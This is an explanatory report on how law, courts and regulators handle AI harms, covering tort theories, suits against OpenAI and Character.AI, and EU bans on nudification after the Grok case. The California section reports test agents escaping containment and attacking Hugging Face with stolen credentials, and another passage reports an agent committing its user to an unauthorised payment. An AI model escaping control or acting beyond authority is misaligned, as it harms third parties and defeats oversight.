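Companies abroad can ignore a fine. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its questions, and 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court. Regulators have more influence over a company with local customers or assets. Italy has effectively excluded the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from its market for failing to deal with privacy law, but the exclusion doesn't remove copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

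### Is existing law enough?

People who think existing laws are enough can point out that those laws already forbid many of the worst acts, and that prosecutors didn't need an AI statute to send Nelson to prison. General laws also don't go out of date each time the technology changes. Ferguson adds that if Congress does write new laws, it shouldn't listen only to the leading AI companies about how they want to be regulated.

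The cases support this view best when someone deliberately does harm, or when a regulator can quickly threaten a company's access to a market. They support it much less when a company could cheaply prevent its customers from harming strangers. The FTC decided it had no case against Rytr, and the company that cloned Biden's voice paid no penalty. Ofcom could fine a nudification site for its missing age checks, but those checks don't protect the women in the pictures. Other harms, such as higher electricity bills, fall outside all of these laws unless somebody also deceived or defrauded the customers.

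Regulators can sometimes use old laws to act before any damage is done. The Irish data protection regulator, for example, stopped Meta before it had trained on the posts. The regulator could do that only because the training would have used personal data. Data protection officials would have no similar power over a model whose main danger was its ability to find flaws in software.

A new statute wouldn't solve every problem in these cases either. It wouldn't give regulators more investigators or make a foreign company pay. New Hampshire lost its case against Kramer even though it had laws specifically about elections. Wang and Barocas argue that regulators will need new tools to enforce any law on generative AI, old or new. Legislatures could close some gaps with small amendments. For example, Congress could let the FTC fine companies for a first unfair practice, or extend the impersonation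 rule to cover impersonation of relatives and friends.

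## Can courts make AI companies pay for harm?

A victim of an AI product can sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act. Such suits rely on tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Judges built most of American tort law case by case, so they can apply it to chatbots without a new statute. In 2024, families began suing AI companies over deaths, and states have since brought their own cases, but none of these suits seems to have reached a verdict as of early December 2026.

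### What a claimant must prove

Most claimants start with negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a loss the law recognises. American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The voice-cloning company that refused to spend $5m to stop $20m of fraud would fail this test. But its victims might still lose, because American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence to people who had no relationship with the company and lost only money.

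When the fault lies inside a model, plaintiffs have more trouble identifying the precaution its developer should have taken. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in 2025, partly because he had no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done.

Product liability is about the product's safety more than the company's conduct. A claimant can argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger. Courts use two main tests for design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweighed its benefits, which courts usually judge by comparing it with a safer design that the company could have used.

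The claimant must first persuade the court that software is a product rather than a service. According to the National Law Review, developers may also argue that the usual tests don't fit because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. That argument is stronger against complaints about the model itself than against complaints about the features around it, because a company can say exactly how its age check works and whether a conversation about suicide triggers an alert.

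Under strict liability, reasonable care is no defence. Lawyers also call product liability strict, although its tests for design and warnings often depend on what was reasonable. Full strict liability applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which are uncommon and remain very risky however carefully people carry them out. Ordinary chatbots would be hard to add because AI use is common, with more than a billion users. Testing agents that can break into computers is a better candidate.

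Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Usually a government sues, and it can ask the court to order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed care, took too little and so caused a recognised loss | Showing what a careful developer would have done |
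| Product liability | A defect in the design or warnings caused the injury | Showing that software is a product and a safer design existed |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An abnormally dangerous activity caused the harm | Persuading a court to add AI to a short list |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a public right | Showing harm to the public and not just to particular people |

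### How the threat of a lawsuit changes a company's choice

Shavell's model of liability shows when the threat of having to pay makes a company careful. The company spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. A company that must pay for all the harm chooses x to minimise:

x + p(x)h

This is also the total cost to society, so the company makes the choice that society would want. It keeps spending until another dollar of precautions would save less than a dollar of expected harm. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. If its assets, A, are smaller than the harm, it minimises a different sum, in which "min" means the smaller of the two amounts:

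x + p(x)min(h, A)

Suppose $50m a year of precautions would cut the yearly chance of a $10bn disaster from 1% to 0.2%.

| $m a year | Without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Expected damages, if the company can pay in full | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Expected damages, if the company has $2bn | 20 | 4 | 16 |

A company that can pay in full for the harm it causes would spend $50m a year on precautions to save $80m in expected damages. A company with $2bn in assets would save only $16m, because it can't pay more than it has. So it takes no precautions, and society is $30m a year worse off. It would need assets of more than $6.25bn before the precautions paid for themselves.

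That threshold assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes the precautions owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. It therefore takes them if their $50m cost is less than 1% of its assets, which means once it has more than $5bn. So negligence can make a moderately rich company careful when strict liability would not.

Strict liability has a different advantage in that it affects whether the company releases the product at all. Suppose the product earns $15m a year after paying for precautions, but the remaining risk still causes $20m a year in expected harm to society, so the product does more harm than good. Under negligence, a company that takes those precautions doesn't have to pay for the remaining harm, so it releases the product. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so a company with enough assets to cover the harm would keep the product off the market.

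The judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the damages it owes, is worst with very small companies and with catastrophic harms. The owner of a small nudification site may have almost nothing for a victim to collect. OpenAI, which was worth over $850bn when Florida sued it, could probably survive a $10bn judgment. But a million deaths, valued at $10m each, would come to $10 trillion, which is nearly 12 times that valuation and more than any lawsuit could collect, even if the courts still functioned after such a disaster.

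### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way round this in 2024. When a company causes a smaller accident that it can afford to pay for, courts would also charge it for the risk of a disaster. If an AI agent escapes and does minor damage, for example, the company would compensate the victims and pay punitive damages on top, based on how much worse things could have gone. Weil would pair this with strict liability for advanced AI and compulsory insurance.

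In the example above, the company with $2bn would leave $8bn of the harm from a disaster unpaid. At a 1% chance a year, the expected shortfall is $80m a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a minor escape, and the precautions would cut this to 2%. If a court charged $800m for each minor escape, the company could expect to pay $80m a year without the precautions, which equals the expected shortfall.

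| $m a year | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages for the disaster | 20 | 4 |
| Expected punitive damages for minor escapes | 80 | 16 |
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 50 |
| Total cost to the company | 100 | 70 |

The company now saves $30m by being careful, and it never has to pay more than it owns for a minor escape.

The calculation depends on how much more common minor escapes are than disasters, which nobody knows. If the jury thought they were 100 times as common, when they are really ten times as common, it would charge only $80m for each minor escape. The precautions would then save the company only about $22m, so it would not buy them. An error in the other direction could bankrupt a company over a harmless fault. Juries already estimate uncertain things, such as an injured child's future earnings, but they can check those estimates against other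 people's experience, and there is no such record for AI disasters.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. An $800m award for an escape that did $1m of damage would be 800 times the compensation. Weil's supporters can answer that the Court has also let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, though it did so in a case about a fraud whose possible gains were fairly easy to estimate.

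Companies would also have a strong reason to hide their near misses, the incidents regulators and other developers most need to learn about. The scheme also does nothing about a disaster that comes without a smaller accident first. It seems best suited to risks such as runaway agents, which have already caused many small accidents.

### Suits over suicides

The cases that have progressed furthest concern users and their families. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First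 Amendment.

Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and those of several other families. The terms are confidential, so other developers have little idea how much they might have to pay over a death. Because the case settled, the main precedent is still a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed that November, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises their central accusation, that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated people.

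The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described the theories in one of the OpenAI cases as "untested". The plaintiffs argued that ChatGPT's humanlike manner hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it instead of human support, and that OpenAI should have warned them. They also argued that the company was in effect practising psychotherapy without a licence.

Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, helped file four suits against OpenAI in October 2026, after helping with a dozen earlier ones, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A single California judge now has many of these suits and can settle their shared legal questions once.

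Causation is likely to be the hardest of these questions. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, so they did not count anyone else's carelessness as its legal cause. They made exceptions for defendants such as hospitals, which have a duty to protect the person. The families need a judge either to extend those exceptions to chatbot companies or to find that the chatbot's influence was strong enough to count as a cause without an exception. They must also show that the conversations made a difference to someone who may already have been in distress.

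A company's terms of service may send users' disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Bystanders don't face this obstacle because they never accepted those terms.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines nearly every theory described above. Its ten counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud, public nuisance and several breaches of the state's consumer protection law. Florida wants damages, an order to stop the practices and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

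The state applies both tests for defective design, arguing that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm or violence and that the dangers outweigh the benefits. But the design count is vague about a safer alternative. Florida proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and more attention to the company's own safety researchers. A court would probably want to know which feature OpenAI should have changed and how that would have prevented a particular injury.

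The suit also combines harms to users with harms to other people. Lost thinking skills are at most an internality, meaning a harm to themselves that users fail to take into account, whereas the victims of a mass shooting may never have used ChatGPT. A single award could cover both kinds of harm, but each would need very different evidence of causation.

A federal judge returned Florida's case against OpenAI to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would be a drastic remedy before a trial. The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

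On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by saying ChatGPT was safe when the company had reason to know otherwise. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count about testing autonomous agents.

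A deception claim lets the states avoid some of the problems the families face. They can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that ChatGPT caused any one death. But a company could respond by making more modest claims about safety without changing the product.

The approach spread quickly. Kentucky had sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states could adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own consumer and privacy laws. Including Florida's, nine state courts will consider similar claims against OpenAI, and they may well disagree with one another.

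### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's suit of November 16, 2026, is more clearly about an externality. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI was testing experimental models without the safeguards it puts on its public ones. In July 2026, agents running on these models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

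The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a shared message board and some 700 of them joined the attack, making roughly 17,600 hostile moves.

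California argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew what the models could do and, in the weeks beforehand, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were using other people's computers. The company has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. Some reached other organisations' employee records, which included names, birth dates and addresses.

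California argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public with promises of secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General argues that people who use the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments, which is also the economic objection to negative externalities.

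OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' break-ins might show that the problem is hard, but a whole industry can be careless under ordinary negligence principles.

It is unclear whether the nuisance claim will succeed. California's courts have read the doctrine broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and the companies later settled for $305m. Oklahoma's highest court read it much more narrowly in 2021, when it threw out a $465m award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI can argue that its agents broke into particular private systems and did not interfere with a right that everyone shares. California responds that any computer connected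 to the internet is at risk.

| Remedy sought | What it would do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Order OpenAI to change how it tests models | A judge must decide what safe testing requires |
| Abatement | Make OpenAI end the nuisance | The danger changes with every new model |
| Disgorgement | Take away profits from the unlawful conduct | Testing earns nothing until a model is on sale |
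| Civil penalties | $2,500 per violation from each defendant | The total depends on how the court counts violations |

If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts can also count misleading statements as violations, which can make the total much larger. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh, for about 242,000 violations at $1,250 each. Any penalties would not necessarily go to the organisations that the agents attacked, which would have to sue for their own losses.

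The injunction may matter most. OpenAI ended its September pause in training after six days, according to Headwaters Wire. The company could decide for itself when to resume, which it could not do under a court order.

### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, so the victim of a defamatory post usually can't sue the social network. The protection does not cover content the company helped to create.

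A chatbot's user normally supplies a question and the company's model composes the answer, so the company looks much more like an author than a host. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and Section 230's two main authors have said they don't think the law covers generated text. But the Supreme Court has not decided whether it does. Character.AI relied mainly on the First Amendment in the Garcia case, which may indicate that its lawyers doubted Section 230 would protect it.

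Companies have a better argument for Section 230 protection when a chatbot repeats what somebody else wrote. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that a website loses this protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, a chatbot that accurately quotes a defamatory article might stay protected, but one that invents a murder conviction would not. Nudification software would also fare poorly under it, because the user uploads a lawful photograph and the software adds the part that makes it harmful. A site that only hosts the finished picture can still invoke Section 230 against most private suits.

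### Does a user's crime let the company off?

Companies can also argue that a criminal, not their product, caused the harm. In tort law, a stranger's crime often breaks the chain of causation. It does not if the company's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime, as when a hotel gives a guest's room key to a thief. Deliberate misuse is therefore not a complete defence, and the dispute is usually about what the company could foresee.

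Federal suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, will test whether courts can make AI companies pay for harm. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). When it asked for three suits to be dismissed, it added that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

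OpenAI's argument is strong if the gunman asked for facts that anyone could find in a library, but weaker if he revealed his plans and the model kept helping.

A stalking victim who sued OpenAI in California under the name Doe has better evidence that the harm was foreseeable, if her account is right. She says she reported the stalker's use of ChatGPT to the company, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Such a warning would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Police later arrested the stalker, and prosecutors charged him with offences including bomb threats. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Doe's claims include negligence and defective design.

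Even when a crime was foreseeable, the victim must generally prove to a civil court that the company's carelessness more likely than not made the difference. In the earlier comparison with banks, a consent check would have stopped $12m of $20m in voice-clone fraud if swindlers had no other software. The chance that it would have saved a typical victim is therefore 60%, which is enough to win. If swindlers could have switched to an open-weight model, the check would have stopped only $1m, and the chance falls to 5%. Every victim would then lose in court, even though the company's carelessness cost them $1m in total.

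When an AI agent causes harm, sometimes nobody chose the harmful act. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously. A company can still dispute whether it could have foreseen the harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses the suggestion that courts should ask only whether this general kind of failure was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was. Yao accepts that this test helps to establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can divide fault between a developer and a user.

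Yao would have courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent went beyond the task the user had authorised. In one case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to approach the organisers, but not to commit him to a payment. Tort law already draws a similar line for employees. An employer is liable for harm caused by a delivery driver who takes a short detour, but usually not for harm caused by one who goes off on personal business.

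The comparison is imperfect because an errant driver, unlike an AI agent, can be sued personally. Yao therefore proposes strict product liability when an agent departs from any plan its user endorsed, which would make the company that designed it bear the loss. Because this approach depends on complete records, Yao wants developers to have a duty to keep them.

### New rules in Europe and China

European Union legislation has settled some questions that are still being argued in American courts. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

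The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker exploiting a defect in an AI product, does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

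The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a grandfather who wires money to a voice-cloning swindler cannot use it to recover the money. A woman harmed by a nudification app might have a claim if she suffers a recognised psychiatric injury and can show that the app was defective. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025.

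China is relying on its existing statutes. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil disputes over AI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that the articles interpret the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law for cases about deepfakes, cloned voices and false answers. They cover violations of people's rights in their image, voice and reputation.

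Chinese courts had already applied these laws to AI. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, after companies turned recordings of her voice into an AI product without her consent. She did not have to show that anyone had used the voice for fraud. This right gives voice-cloning companies a reason to ask for consent, but it helps only people who discover the copy and can find out who made it.

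The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a user who had received false information about a university from a chatbot. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. Under the EU directive, the user would not have had to prove fault, but someone who lost only time or money because of bad information would not have been compensated.

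## When are AI products banned outright?

A court can order a company to compensate the victim of a fake nude, but the victim's colleagues will still remember the picture, and many nudification sites have too little money to pay. Some governments have therefore tried to prevent such images by banning the products that make them.

A ban makes economic sense when nearly every use of a product does more harm than good. Society loses little benefit, and nobody has to work out how large a tax or a damages award should be. Few AI products are that harmful. The EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring and the scraping of pictures from the internet to build face-recognition databases. Nudification apps, which make fake nude images of real people, are a strong candidate for such a list because they have hardly any other use. General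 image models are a harder case because they can make the same images but also have many harmless uses.

### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought the social network X in March 2025. That December, X added a button that let users alter pictures other people had posted. Users could also request changes by mentioning Grok in a reply, and neither method required permission from the person in the picture. Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis, undress them or change their poses, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

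Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images made by Grok at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok produced on X over 11 days. About 100 were sexualised images that appeared to show children, and the group scaled this up. Because that number is so small, the true figure could easily be 19,000 or 28,000. The group also estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images of people of all ages, but this included pictures of people in swimwear, and the group couldn't tell who had agreed to the pictures.

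X at first held users responsible, with its safety account warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 9, 2026, X changed Grok so that only paying subscribers could ask it for pictures in replies. Within a week, X said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

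The restrictions did not work well. Reuters journalists then gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it the person had not agreed. It produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 attempts later that month. Rival chatbots refused the same requests, which suggests better safeguards were available. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

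Indonesia and Malaysia reacted fastest, blocking Grok in January and letting it return within weeks, after X promised safeguards. In March an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day. Larger regulators have been slower. Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations of X in January. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October, and Vergnolle described the Commission's case as undecided on December 3.

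The Commission is using the risk-assessment rules in the Digital Services Act. X published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one, it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If platforms can choose which of their products to assess, they can leave out the most dangerous ones.

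### What the EU now forbids

The new prohibition is part of a law meant to simplify the AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It has applied since December 2, 2026.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes two bans in the EU AI Act. Article 5(1)(ba) makes it illegal to market, put into service or use an AI system that produces realistic pictures, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(bb) does the same for systems that produce child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. This second ban has an exception where national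 law gives someone a defence, which can cover police work and safety testing.

A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

| Case | Does the EU ban apply? |
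|---|---|
| A site offers to undress people in uploaded photos | Yes, unless it reliably obtains their consent |
| A general image model undresses people on a simple request | Yes, if its safeguards are inadequate |
| A business uses a well-guarded model to make a fake nude of a critic | To the business, but probably not to the developer |
| A man makes a fake nude of a colleague at home | Probably not to him, because the Act exempts purely personal use |
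| A chatbot puts a real woman in an ordinary bikini | No |

Many of the Grok requests were for bikini pictures. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes from the ban partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. It also excludes cartoons and edits that don't make a picture more explicit, such as a new background. So nobody can tell how many of Grok's three million sexualised images the ban would have covered.

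Companies can be fined up to €35m or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Jarovsky explains that for small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification company with a turnover of €2m could therefore be fined at most €140,000.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and the Commission supervises those built into the largest platforms. Grok on X falls into both categories. For systems built into these platforms, officials are supposed to look first at the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, but X left Grok out of its assessment, so they would have had little to start from. The AI Office can also open its own investigation.

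### When are a general model's safeguards good enough?

If a ban covered only apps intended for making fake nudes, a company could easily avoid it by calling its app a photo editor. A ban on every model capable of making them would cover most image generators. The safeguards test is a compromise between the two. It lets a developer sell a model that could make fake nudes if the developer takes proper care to prevent this, which resembles the negligence standard in tort law.

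The regulation lists possible safeguards, including removing certain pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and responding to reports of abuse. The safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider that still controls its system, for example through a website, may also have to watch for misuse.

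This leaves a lot of room for argument. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the introduction allows safeguards that sufficiently reduce it, and neither gives a number. Suppose people try a million times a month to undress someone with a popular model. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of those attempts still lets through 1,000 images a month. An engineer might call that reliable, but the women in those images would have good reason to disagree.

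Comparing a product with its competitors makes the test less vague. If several chatbots refuse a simple request and one grants it in most attempts, that chatbot's developer will struggle to show that its safeguards match the state of the art. A fixed list of required filters would be clearer, but offenders would soon learn how to get round it. Cases where users put effort into getting round the safeguards will be harder to judge. Developers must account for foreseeable tricks that need no "significant technical modification", but it is not obvious whether adding a small, free file that changes a model's behaviour counts as one.

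Before the law was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, warned that the ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI. It argued that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when someone else misuses their system or bypasses its protections. The final text largely reflects this, but developers must also correct misuse they observe or learn about. Their obligations depend partly on how they released the model, so open-weight developers may have to do less.

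The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before the guidelines are final.

### Punishing the person who makes the image

Criminal law can apply to someone who makes a fake nude and never shares it. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and making one, or asking someone else to, became a crime in February 2026. EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise making and then sharing such images, but EU law doesn't require them to punish someone who keeps the image private.

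This approach leaves the makers of general software alone, but the police must find the offender, who often uses an anonymous account. Many offenders are also children. South Korean police identified 682 suspects in deepfake sex crimes in 2024, and about 80% were teenagers. The threat of prison may do little to deter a 14-year-old who thinks the picture is a joke.

### Banning only nudification apps

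British ministers announced in December 2025 that they would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools. Prosecutors would need to show what a tool is for, which is easy when its site advertises that purpose. They would not have to assess anyone's safeguards, and developers of general models would face no new costs. But a law limited to these tools would not have covered Grok, which was built for many other purposes.

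The EU's ban covers both kinds of product, but enforcing it against small foreign sites will be difficult. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, therefore want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties too. These companies are easier to find, and a site that can't take payments has no reason to keep running. The European Commission took a step in this direction on the first day of the ban, when it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

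### Removing images within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish a sexual image of an identifiable adult without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three years for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek fines of more than $50,000 even for a first violation.

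In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act. There is little public evidence yet of how the FTC is enforcing the removal duty.

Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit. Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU for setting no deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

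The 48-hour deadline helps most with pictures that would otherwise stay online for years. It helps less in the first few days, because the 48 hours begin only when the victim finds the picture and reports it. If a picture gets half as many views each day as the day before, three-quarters of its views come in the first two days. The Act also doesn't cover the app that made the image, since a nudification app is not a forum for users' posts.

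### Have the bans reduced the harm?

The EU's ban is only days old, so the evidence mostly shows how much remains to be done. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on December 2. In October, the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide. Most seemed to rely on a checkbox or warning where users confirm they have consent, which is weak protection because users are the people most likely to lie about it.

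Mantzarlis also reports a test of ten sites. To avoid undressing a real person, the test used a realistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began generating a nude image without payment, and six showed the result for free. The test can't prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only identifiable people. But a site that checked for consent should have asked for proof of it before starting. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by volunteers.

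Part of the problem may be that the fines are too small. About a sixth of the visits came from the EU. If the €2m company also got a sixth of its revenue there, it would earn about €330,000 a year from the EU, compared with a maximum fine of €140,000. Even if it paid that fine every year, staying would be profitable as long as its costs were less than about 58% of that revenue. Authorities can also order it to withdraw the product, but an operator who hides abroad can ignore the order as easily as the fine.

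Earlier efforts had some success against individual sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification sites in August 2024, and within about a year ten had gone offline, either in the city or everywhere. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. These closures don't show how many users stopped using such sites and how many moved to others. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to what they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a new site doesn't need to develop its own model.

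Search engines can also keep listing a site's pages after it closes. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the parliament's women. This measure is broad, since manipulated images of only eight members were live on the sites. Twenty-two members appeared on pages that put a link to an AI tool beside their name and biography or portrait. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had gone offline, for example because the authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to delete such results automatically.

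### Free speech

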